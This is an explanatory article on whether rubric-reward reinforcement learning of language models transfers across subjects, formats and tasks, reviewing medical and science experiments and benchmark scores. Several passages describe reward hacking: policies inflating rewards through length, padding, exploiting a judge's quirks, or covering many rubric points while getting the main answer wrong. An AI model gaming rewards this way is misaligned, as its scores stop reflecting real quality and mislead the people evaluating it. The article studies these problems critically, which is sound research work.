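# Does training on rubric rewards in one domain improve a language model in others?

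## Rubric rewards and what counts as transfer

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then goes through further training that shapes how it answers people. In one form of this further training, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and each response receives a number called the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model the policy during this training.

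For mathematics and code, a short program can compute the reward. This is called a verifiable reward because it comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as whether an answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. Probably the best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models. One rule checked the final answer or ran code against test cases, and another rewarded the required layout. Training with only these two rewards raised accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%.

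The same model remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, where a program can't check responses against an answer key. For these requests, DeepSeek's researchers used learned reward models, which are networks trained on pairs of better and worse responses to score new ones. They used these networks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them seemed to lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure. Reward hacking is much easier when a network scores prose than when a rule matches numbers.

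A rubric is one attempt to fill this gap. The idea comes from schools, where teachers mark essays against stated criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check separately. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the rubric reward is the number computed from those decisions. Some rubrics are generic and apply the same few criteria to every prompt ("the response is concise"), while a prompt-specific rubric lists what a good response to one particular prompt should contain.

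In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two OpenAI models to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The models worked from a reference answer, so the information in a rubric is limited to what that answer and the model supplied.

### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues turned verdicts into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation the judge rules on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

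$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct".

In implicit aggregation the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns one overall score:

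$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y}) = f_{\phi}\big(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

The $d_j$ are the criteria with their importance labels, and $f_\phi$ is the judge, which gives a score from 1 to 10 that the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose weights, but we also can't see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

The explicit formula is easy to work by hand. One prompt in RaR-Science, the science half of the collection, asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and about the role of $K_{sp}$ (a constant that describes how far a salt dissolves) and "immulcifiers", presumably emulsifiers. The reference answer is one sentence: boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven items. The dataset gives each a numerical weight, but Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with one fixed value per category for training.

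| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains "like dissolves like" from the polarity of the solvents | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses the role of $K_{sp}$ | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains how emulsifiers could change solubility | Important | 0.7 |
| Analyses the chemical properties of acid and solvents | Important | 0.7 |
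| Adds further examples or detail | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The training setup words pitfalls positively, so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. The weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every item except the correct answer earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A strict judge might also withhold credit for the item on chemical properties, since the analysis would support the wrong conclusion, and the reward would fall to 0.68. A word-for-word copy of the reference answer earns the first essential item, and also the pitfall item because it never mentions $K_{sp}$, for a reward of 1.9/5.3, or 0.36.

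### One step of GRPO

What a reward of 0.81 does to the policy depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Most of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. A step begins with the policy sampling a group of $G$ responses to one prompt; both DeepSeek and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The judge or the checking program gives each response a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

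$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Finally the weights $\theta$ move in the direction that increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes the incentive to move very far on one batch, and the last term penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

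Suppose the policy writes four responses to the boric acid question. The table compares the rubric reward with a verifiable reward that checks only the direction of solubility.

| Response | Rubric reward | Advantage | Answer check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all seven criteria | 1.00 | +1.31 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Meets all but the correct answer | 0.81 | +0.54 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Meets both essential items and the pitfall item | 0.55 | −0.54 | 1 | +0.58 |
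| Repeats the reference answer | 0.36 | −1.31 | 1 | +0.58 |

With the rubric reward, this step makes the wrong response more likely and two correct ones less likely. The group is invented, and 0.81 would have been below the average if most of the responses had been complete and correct. Still, the example shows that a weighted sum can teach a model to cover many points, almost regardless of whether the main one is right. That habit could raise scores on other rubric-graded tests in any subject without helping on exams with fixed answers, so an experiment's results could depend heavily on which tests it uses.

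### The tests

Eight benchmarks recur in the experiments on rubric rewards.

- HealthBench measures the quality of replies in 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, about 48,000 criteria in all, and the score is the share of available points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the standard judge is GPT-4.1, which agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with one another.
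- GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 198 four-way multiple-choice questions, scored by accuracy. Guessing gives 25%. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, the set keeps only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.
- MedQA tests medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, also scored by accuracy.
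- ResearchQA covers scholarly questions in 75 fields. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, had a model draw 21,400 questions and their rubrics from survey articles; a judge rates how fully a response covers each item, from 0 to 4, and the score is average coverage.
- IFEval measures literal obedience to instructions such as a minimum word count. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, and the score is the percentage followed.
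- Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult requests from real users. In the version that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe, a judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, in both orders, and the score is a win rate.
- WritingBench has 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to fiction. For each task Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, had a model generate five criteria; a specially trained critic model marks each from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean.
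- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the contest in the DeepSeek result above. Each problem has a number as its answer, and the score is the share of correct answers.

GPQA-Diamond, MedQA, IFEval and AIME are scored without a judge of quality, so it is harder for a model to raise its scores through style. A model can still gain on a multiple-choice exam by learning to state its choice in a form that the scoring program can read. Gunjal and colleagues guarded against this by sending answers the program couldn't read to a second model for checking.

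### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer" covers several different findings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Transfer across subjects is improvement on the same kind of task in a subject left out of training. A clean example would be a policy that trained on ResearchQA's health questions and then covered more rubric items on the humanities questions, since the question form and rubric style stay the same and only the knowledge changes.

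Transfer across formats means improving on a different kind of test in the same subject. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with rubric rewards on open-ended science prompts, and its accuracy rose on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions. This gain was less predictable than it sounds, because a rubric can give points for a thorough explanation of a wrong answer, as the boric acid example shows, while a multiple-choice exam gives none.

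Transfer across tasks means improvement on a different kind of work from the training tasks. In *QUBRIC* (2026), rubric training on instruction-following data alone raised a model's average score on three benchmarks outside the training data by 6.31 percentage points. On one of them, PLawBench, which consists of legal tasks, the gains were largest on open-ended drafting (12.6 points) and advice (10.7), and smallest on case analysis that relies on legal knowledge (3.2). This pattern fits a model that learned to organise its answers better without learning much law.

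Many experiments change several things at once. Training on medical conversations and testing on AIME, for example, changes the subject, the format and the task, so if scores do not improve, it is unclear which change prevented transfer.

### What to ask of each experiment

A benchmark can be new to a model and still be close to its training data. *Rubrics as Rewards* deliberately matched its science prompts to the categories of GPQA-Diamond, so a gain on that benchmark is evidence of transfer across formats, but not of transfer to untrained subjects. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training a small model on about 900 instruction-following examples raised its pass rate by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. Other teams built both benchmarks, so the gains are unlikely to come only from learning one team's way of writing rubrics. But following instructions over a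 conversation is close to what the model had practised, and the experiment did not isolate a cause.

If the model that supplies the training reward also scores the test, any quirk in its judging that the policy has learned to exploit will raise both the reward and the test score. Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini in both roles. A stronger reference judge, used only to check the finished policy, gives better protection, though judges from the same company may share biases. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's models lower.

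Length is the best-documented quirk. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they controlled for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. The effect persists with rubrics. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, found that longer responses earned higher rubric scores even with the same question and judge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects HealthBench scores for length using $s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$, where $s$ is the score as a fraction of 1 and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. On HealthBench Hard, a harder version of the test, $c$ is $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, so an answer of 4,100 characters, roughly the average for the report's own model, loses about 16 points out of 100. Training can add to the problem.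 *OR Else* (2026) cites earlier work that found a bias towards longer responses in GRPO itself.

A long answer is not necessarily a hacked one, though. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet two families of models, one writing about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, had nearly equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868). Longer answers to a given question probably scored higher because they tended to cover more of the criteria. Those answers were very short by HealthBench's standards, so the finding may not apply there. Studies that report answer length make it easier to check for padding. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), which trained on medical rubrics, the average answer shrank from 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 364, so padding cannot explain a gain, although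 other shortcuts still could.

Finally, evidence of transfer should include a comparison with other training. Almost any reinforcement learning may improve a model somewhat, for instance by teaching it to finish its answers, so a gain over the starting model does not show that the rubrics caused it. *QUBRIC* compares rubric rewards with two other kinds of training. Its starting model averaged 56.41 on the three outside benchmarks. Training with verifiable format checks on the same pool of user requests raised the average to 56.74, and training with verifiable rewards in mathematics brought no improvement. Ordinary rubric rewards on the original requests raised it to 58.08, and the full method, which rewrites the requests and designs rubrics to go with them, raised it to 62.72. Rubric rewards on the original requests therefore account for 1.67 points of the full method's 6.31-point gain.

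## Medical and science rubrics tested on HealthBench and GPQA

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained one small model several times with the same algorithm and prompts, changing only how the judge scored the responses. The results came out in July 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They conclude that skills learned from rubrics generalise beyond rubric-graded tests. The scores give some support for this when the test format changes, but the experiment did not test a change of subject.

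### The questions and their rubrics

The medical dataset, RaR-Medicine, has 20,166 prompts, averaging 45 words, from public collections of reasoning problems. Half ask for a diagnosis, 16% concern treatment, and about 2% concern medical ethics. *ClinAlign* (2026), a later study of training on clinicians' preferences, describes the dataset as mainly exam-style question answering. HealthBench's prompts, by contrast, are conversations, and its themes include emergency referrals, asking the user for missing context, and responding under uncertainty. HealthBench therefore tests a policy trained on RaR-Medicine on an unfamiliar kind of medical prompt, using rubrics by different authors.

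The science dataset, RaR-Science, has 20,625 prompts. Based on its topic counts, about 47% are physics, 43% are chemistry, and the rest are biology. These are GPQA's three subjects, a match Gunjal and colleagues intended.

GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, and the average was 7.5, so the number was usually close to the minimum. In medicine, 31% of the criteria were essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls. An example of an essential criterion in the instructions requires the response to identify a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter.

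The instructions also cover multiple-choice questions. They suggest a criterion for stating "The final answer is (B)" and tell the writer to make it essential when a question needs a clear conclusion. The boric acid rubric has no such criterion, and it is unclear how many rubrics do. Any that do reward the policy for committing to a lettered option, as GPQA requires, so the training may be closer to the test than "open-ended questions to multiple choice" suggests.

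### The scores

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards:

- Direct-Likert: the judge sees the prompt and the response and rates overall quality from 1 to 10. (A Likert scale is a numbered rating scale of the kind used in surveys.)
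- Reference-Likert: the judge also sees the reference answer, and rates how well the response compares with it.
- Generic rubric: the judge checks the same four criteria for every prompt, and each counts equally.
- Explicit rubric: a prompt-specific rubric with explicit aggregation.
- Implicit rubric: the same prompt-specific rubric with implicit aggregation.

The table gives overall scores from the ICLR version, in percent. Policies in the HealthBench column were trained on RaR-Medicine and those in the GPQA column on RaR-Science, so each of the last five rows describes two separately trained policies.

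| Model or reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (its developer's instruction-tuned version) | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| Generic rubric | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Direct-Likert | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Reference-Likert | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Explicit rubric | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Implicit rubric | 31.2 | 37.6 |

Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement over Direct-Likert of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. In the table's overall scores, the implicit rubric leads Direct-Likert by 5.7 percentage points on HealthBench and 2.8 on GPQA, which are relative improvements of 22% and 8%. HealthBench divides its criteria into five axes, such as accuracy and completeness, and the 31% may come from one of them.

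Its lead over Reference-Likert is much smaller, at 2.3 and 1.1 points. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's independent review of the field, calls these gains marginal, which seems right. Most of the improvement did not require a rubric, since the Reference-Likert policies achieved 90% of the implicit rubric's improvement over the starting model on HealthBench and 81% on GPQA.

The CT scan example suggests why. A judge given only the prompt has to identify the best scan for ureteric stones itself, and gpt-4o-mini may not be able to. If a rubric or reference answer names the scan, the judge only has to look for it in the response. Both give a fairly weak judge correct information, and the rubric also breaks that information into separate points and shows which matter most.

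The implicit rubric also beat the explicit one, by 1.5 points on HealthBench and 0.7 on GPQA. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights are brittle, but the weights seem to have mattered little, since removing the importance labels or the pitfall criteria caused only minimal drops. They suspect the pitfalls added little because models are bad at predicting the mistakes a policy will make. There may be a simpler problem with the pitfalls. The instructions require each one to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes the mistake itself. The explicit formula gives credit for every criterion a response meets, so any pitfall that went into training without a positive rewording would have rewarded the mistake.

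How much weight can a lead of one or two points bear? A separate set of runs on the medical data gives a rough idea. Gunjal and colleagues replaced the training judge with three open Qwen models of different sizes and scored the resulting policies:

| Training judge | Implicit rubric | Direct-Likert |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0 | 24.9 |
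| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The rubric came out ahead with every judge, and its lead was largest with the smallest judge. That fits the idea that a rubric makes up for what a judge doesn't know. However, the smallest Qwen judge also produced a better rubric-trained policy than the two larger ones. There is no obvious reason a weaker judge from the same family would be better, so chance can probably produce differences of a point or two between runs. The lead over Direct-Likert on HealthBench looks too large to be chance, but the lead over Reference-Likert is only suggestive.

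### Rubrics with and without reference answers

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations as a test, called HealthBench-1k, and trained on about 3,500 of the others. Four of the policies form a two-by-two comparison, though the judge read the reference answer directly in the Likert runs, while only the model that wrote the rubric saw it in the rubric runs.

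| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating (Likert) | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, implicit aggregation | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Switching to a rubric alone adds 8.1 points, and showing the judge a reference answer alone adds 7.8. Using both adds 12.0 rather than the full 15.9, so their benefits partly overlap. But a rubric still adds 4.2 points when a reference answer is available, a better result for rubrics than in the main experiment.

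In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the weakest rubric variant scored 32.0% and Reference-Likert scored 31.7%. They write that the rubric variant significantly surpasses Reference-Likert, but a gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations is no evidence of a difference. Still, a rubric written by a model with no expert input did about as well as an expert's answer, which could matter a good deal in fields where reference answers are expensive. Fine-tuning the model directly on the experts' answers did much worse, at 20.4%.

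Training on rubrics written by HealthBench's own physicians produced a score of 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% from model-written rubrics with references. Physicians wrote the test's criteria under the same protocol, so the policy trained on their rubrics should have had a clear advantage if the gains came mostly from learning the style of the test's rubrics. Its slightly lower score is some evidence against that explanation, but a single pair of runs can't settle the question.

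The choice of rubric writer made little difference. In an early version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and trained a policy on each set. The policy scored 34.2% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 32.7% with GPT-4o-mini's. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about the same size as the policy, gave 31.9%, within a point of o3-mini's 32.4%. All six sets beat the 23.9% from ratings without a rubric. Medical knowledge that a stronger model put into the rubrics therefore can't explain most of their advantage here, though the judge, presumably still GPT-4o-mini, may also have supplied such knowledge.

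A more likely explanation is that a list of particular points leads the judge to reward responses that cover more of them. HealthBench also mostly rewards coverage, since about 76% of its criteria reward including some content and about 22% reward leaving something out, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The habit of covering more points, which the boric acid example illustrated, would help more on other rubric-graded tests than on exams.

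Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges without training a policy. They took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 make each one worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People checked that the altered answers were worse. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. Rubrics written from reference answers worked best. Part of that advantage may be circular, because the reference answer is presumably the same approved answer the judge is supposed to prefer, and a rubric drawn from it would list its contents. This objection doesn't apply to rubrics written without references, which also beat ratings made without a rubric.

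### Generic against prompt-specific rubrics

The generic rubric did worst of the five rewards. The policy trained on it scored 12.5% on HealthBench, about ten points below the ordinary instruction-tuned model, and 31.7% on GPQA, the same as the starting model. The rubric's four criteria are that the response is correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the common ways responses to it fail. They conclude that effective training needs a separate rubric for each prompt.

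This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Direct-Likert gives the judge no prompt-specific information either, yet it reached 25.5% on HealthBench, twice the generic rubric's score, so the lack of such information can't be the main reason for the collapse. The generic rubric also explicitly aggregated four yes-or-no verdicts with equal weights, which allows only five rewards (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). If gpt-4o-mini can't identify the best scan for ureteric stones, it may pass all 16 responses on all four criteria, including those that recommend the wrong scan. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO. A rating from 1 to 10 at least allows the judge to score one response slightly above another.

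The conciseness criterion may also have hurt performance. It accounts for a quarter of the reward, while most HealthBench points are for content that an answer includes, so a policy could learn to keep its answers short and lose points. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The main comparison does not include a run with the same four criteria and implicit aggregation, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations from the one that Gunjal and colleagues prefer.

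*Health-SCORE* takes a middle course between using the same four criteria for everything and writing a new rubric for every prompt. Its developers took the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing a clinical note or interpreting laboratory results, and grouped them by meaning. One group, for example, combined criteria against invented patient details and invented laboratory results, since both concern claims the prompt does not support. After manual cleaning, they had 29 reusable criteria. For each new prompt, a language model rates how relevant each criterion is, and only the relevant ones count towards the reward. A response gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each undesirable criterion.

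*Health-SCORE* compares this reward in GRPO with four others: a single instruction to be helpful and do what the user asks, five fixed criteria based on HealthBench's axes, prompt-specific rubrics from GPT-4.1, and the physicians' own rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded the results against rubrics that people had written for each test prompt. The policies were therefore not tested on the criteria used to train them, except that those trained on the physicians' rubrics had learned the style of the test rubrics. The paper reports better performance and steadier training with the reusable criteria, and describes them as an effective substitute for expert supervision.

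Two of the tests lay outside the training distribution. HealthBench Hard comes from the same source as the training conversations. CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 clinical scenarios that the team used in translation, has its own rubric categories, centred on safety and effectiveness. Because the 29 criteria come from HealthBench's rubrics, CSEDB is the better check on whether a policy has learned only HealthBench's way of grading. But CSEDB is also a medical benchmark, so even a clear gain on it would not show transfer across subjects.

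Together, the two studies suggest that a useful rubric has to be specific enough for the judge to tell good responses from bad ones, but they don't establish that each prompt needs its own rubric. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because a criterion such as "does not invent facts that the prompt lacks" applies in law or history as easily as in medicine, unlike a criterion about the best scan for ureteric stones.

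### Do the skills generalise?

Gunjal and colleagues argue that gains on GPQA-Diamond show that what the policy learned from rubrics extends beyond rubric-based evaluation. HealthBench is also relevant because its conversations differ from exam-style prompts. But the training judge, gpt-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers. Later work, including *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that weak judges can inflate the scores of policies trained with them.

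Comparing the two rewards partly controls for the judge's quirks, because the Direct-Likert policy trained on the same judge and could have learned them too. But a rubric reward trains a policy to get gpt-4o-mini to accept that a response meets a criterion, which is also how HealthBench awards points. Direct-Likert trains this skill less, so some of the 5.7-point lead could reflect skill at satisfying one particular judge. Regrading the same answers with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard judge, would show how much.

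The low absolute scores are less of a concern, since the model was small and had no instruction tuning. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 69.3 on HealthBench for a rubric-trained Qwen3-14B. That model was newer, twice the size, and also fine-tuned on selected responses, so better rubrics alone can't explain the gap between 31.2 and 69.3.

GPQA avoids the problem of the shared judge, but it has only 198 questions. Each is worth about half a point, so the implicit rubric's lead over Direct-Likert amounts to five or six questions and its lead over Reference-Likert to about two. Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten runs with the answer options in different orders, and their 95% confidence intervals cover the variation between those runs but not the variation from the choice of questions. For a single accuracy near 37%, the standard error from the choice of questions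 is about 3.4 points. Comparisons between policies are somewhat more precise because every policy answers the same questions, but a lead of two questions is still very weak evidence.

The 5.9-point gain over the starting model, or about twelve questions, is more convincing. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had none of this training, also scores 3.3 points above the starting model, so some of the gain probably comes from habits that any decent instruction tuning teaches, such as finishing the reasoning before choosing an option. Training with the generic rubric left the score flat, so GRPO on science questions isn't enough by itself to produce a gain.

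It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubric's criterion about the correct answer and how much from its other criteria. A reward could have used the reference answers to check only the final answer, at least on questions with a short answer, but none of the five rewards does this. Reference-Likert comes closest, and its policy scored 36.5%, against 37.6% for the implicit rubric. If a reward for the final answer alone had done equally well, the GPQA result would be a case of learning science from correct answers, and the phrase "rubric-induced skills" would be hard to defend.

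With those reservations, the science result is modest evidence of transfer across formats. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, also reports GPQA gains, this time from rubrics based on technical documents, which makes the science result less likely to be a fluke.

The experiment doesn't measure transfer across subjects, because Gunjal and colleagues tested each policy only in its own subject. In the early version of the paper, they list the restriction to two domains among the study's limitations and call for tests on other tasks, such as open-ended dialogue. They could have made a first check without any further training by testing the policy trained on medical rubrics on GPQA and the one trained on science rubrics on HealthBench.

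## Medical rubrics tested on exams and outside medicine

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,166 mostly medical prompts and tested it on nine benchmarks, three of them outside medicine. Its HealthBench-Hard score rose by almost 33 points, but its scores on medical exams hardly changed. Outside medicine, two scores rose and one fell.

About 90% of the prompts are medical: 3,616 come from RaR-Medicine and 1,033 from the medical part of RubricHub. The other 517 are general chat and instruction-following requests. The prompts counted as medical are not all about medicine. One that Zhu and colleagues reproduce asks for the neutron dose rate one foot from a radiation source, which is a physics calculation.

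### Consensus rubrics and negative credit

For each prompt, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently proposed 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed faulty criteria and grouped those that made the same point. Only points that all three models had proposed were kept. The final rubrics have at most ten of these consensus criteria plus two fixed ones, on factual correctness and appropriateness, all weighted equally. In a review of only 17 questions, two medical experts who did not know which method had produced which criteria rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, against about 86% of those from a single model.

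The training judge, Qwen3-32B, gives each criterion one of three verdicts, and the reward is their average:

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j, \qquad s_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{correct} \\ 0 & \text{missing} \\ -1 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a rubric has three criteria. With negative credit for wrong answers, a response that gets two right and one wrong earns 1/3, the same as a response that gets one right and ignores the others. Yes-or-no scoring would give them 2/3 and 1/3. It doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so the policy gains by attempting every point. Under negative credit, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A separate penalty applies to responses longer than 6,144 tokens.

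This reduces the reward for covering many points badly but doesn't remove it. With seven equal weights in the boric acid example, the response that gets only the main answer wrong would earn 5/7, while the correct one-line answer would earn 2/7.

The last component handles ties, where all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward and so give GRPO no training signal. The training code splits the tied responses into four pairs, and the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If both verdicts agree, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1.

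### Scores on the nine benchmarks

The starting model was the 4-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. GPT-4.1 graded its responses on HealthBench-Hard after training, so the judge used in training did not also grade the trained model on that test. The other five medical tests have fixed answers. Four are multiple-choice, and PubMedQA has yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The non-medical tests are WritingBench, GPQA-Diamond and IFEval, though GPQA-Diamond includes biology.

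The comparison models include "GRPO + DPO", which Zhu and colleagues trained with the same prompts, rubrics and three verdicts. Its training handles ties through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a separate objective that favours the better response in a pair. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and MedGemma-1.5-4B are existing medical models, and GPT-5 Mini is one of the three rubric writers.

| Benchmark | Starting model | ConRub-Med | GRPO + DPO | HuatuoGPT | MedGemma | GPT-5 Mini |
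|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 45.1 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.7 | 44.2 | 36.9 | 39.4 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 41.4 | 80.6 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.4 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 65.7 | 89.7 |
| **Medical average** | 46.0 | 51.8 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 36.1 | 65.4 |
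| WritingBench | 82.6 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 47.7 | 43.1 | 84.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.0 | 59.4 | 45.2 | 20.7 | 10.9 | 77.0 |
| IFEval | 87.3 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 55.5 | 48.4 | 90.8 |
| **Generalisation average** | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 41.3 | 34.1 | 83.9 |

The medical average rises by 5.8 points, but nearly all of the gain comes from HealthBench-Hard. Without that benchmark, the average rises from 53.9 to 54.3. PubMedQA falls by 4.6 points, or 23 of its 500 questions. The generalisation average also combines very different results. GPQA rises by 17.4 points and WritingBench by 6.2, while IFEval falls by 12.6 even though the training data includes instruction-following prompts.

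ConRub-Med scores slightly above GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench-Hard but 28 points below it on MedXpertQA. The other two rubric writers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score only 16.0 and 10.6 on HealthBench-Hard, but both beat ConRub-Med by more than 20 points on MedXpertQA and MedMCQA. Evidently, the rubric training mostly taught what HealthBench-Hard measures, and that depends little on the knowledge these exams test.

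### How far to trust the non-medical results

Each policy comes from a single training run, so a difference between two of them could be due to chance. But Zhu and colleagues trained seven versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, and some patterns hold in all seven. The exam column in this table averages the five medical tests with fixed answers.

| Training run | HealthBench-Hard | Medical exams | WritingBench | GPQA | IFEval |
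|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.3 | 53.9 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini's rubrics | 26.0 | 53.5 | 88.4 | 48.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics | 23.6 | 54.0 | 88.2 | 49.4 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics | 24.0 | 52.2 | 86.5 | 48.1 | 80.6 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 52.6 | 90.7 | 58.1 | 45.3 |
| Consensus, negative credit | 36.4 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
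| Same, with DPO for ties | 17.5 | 48.1 | 86.4 | 45.2 | 77.5 |
| Same, with pairwise advantages (ConRub-Med) | 39.0 | 54.3 | 88.8 | 59.4 | 74.7 |

Every run raised scores on HealthBench-Hard, WritingBench and GPQA and lowered them on IFEval. No run raised the exam average by as much as a point. I would be surprised if repeated runs reversed the direction of these changes, but their sizes look much less reliable.

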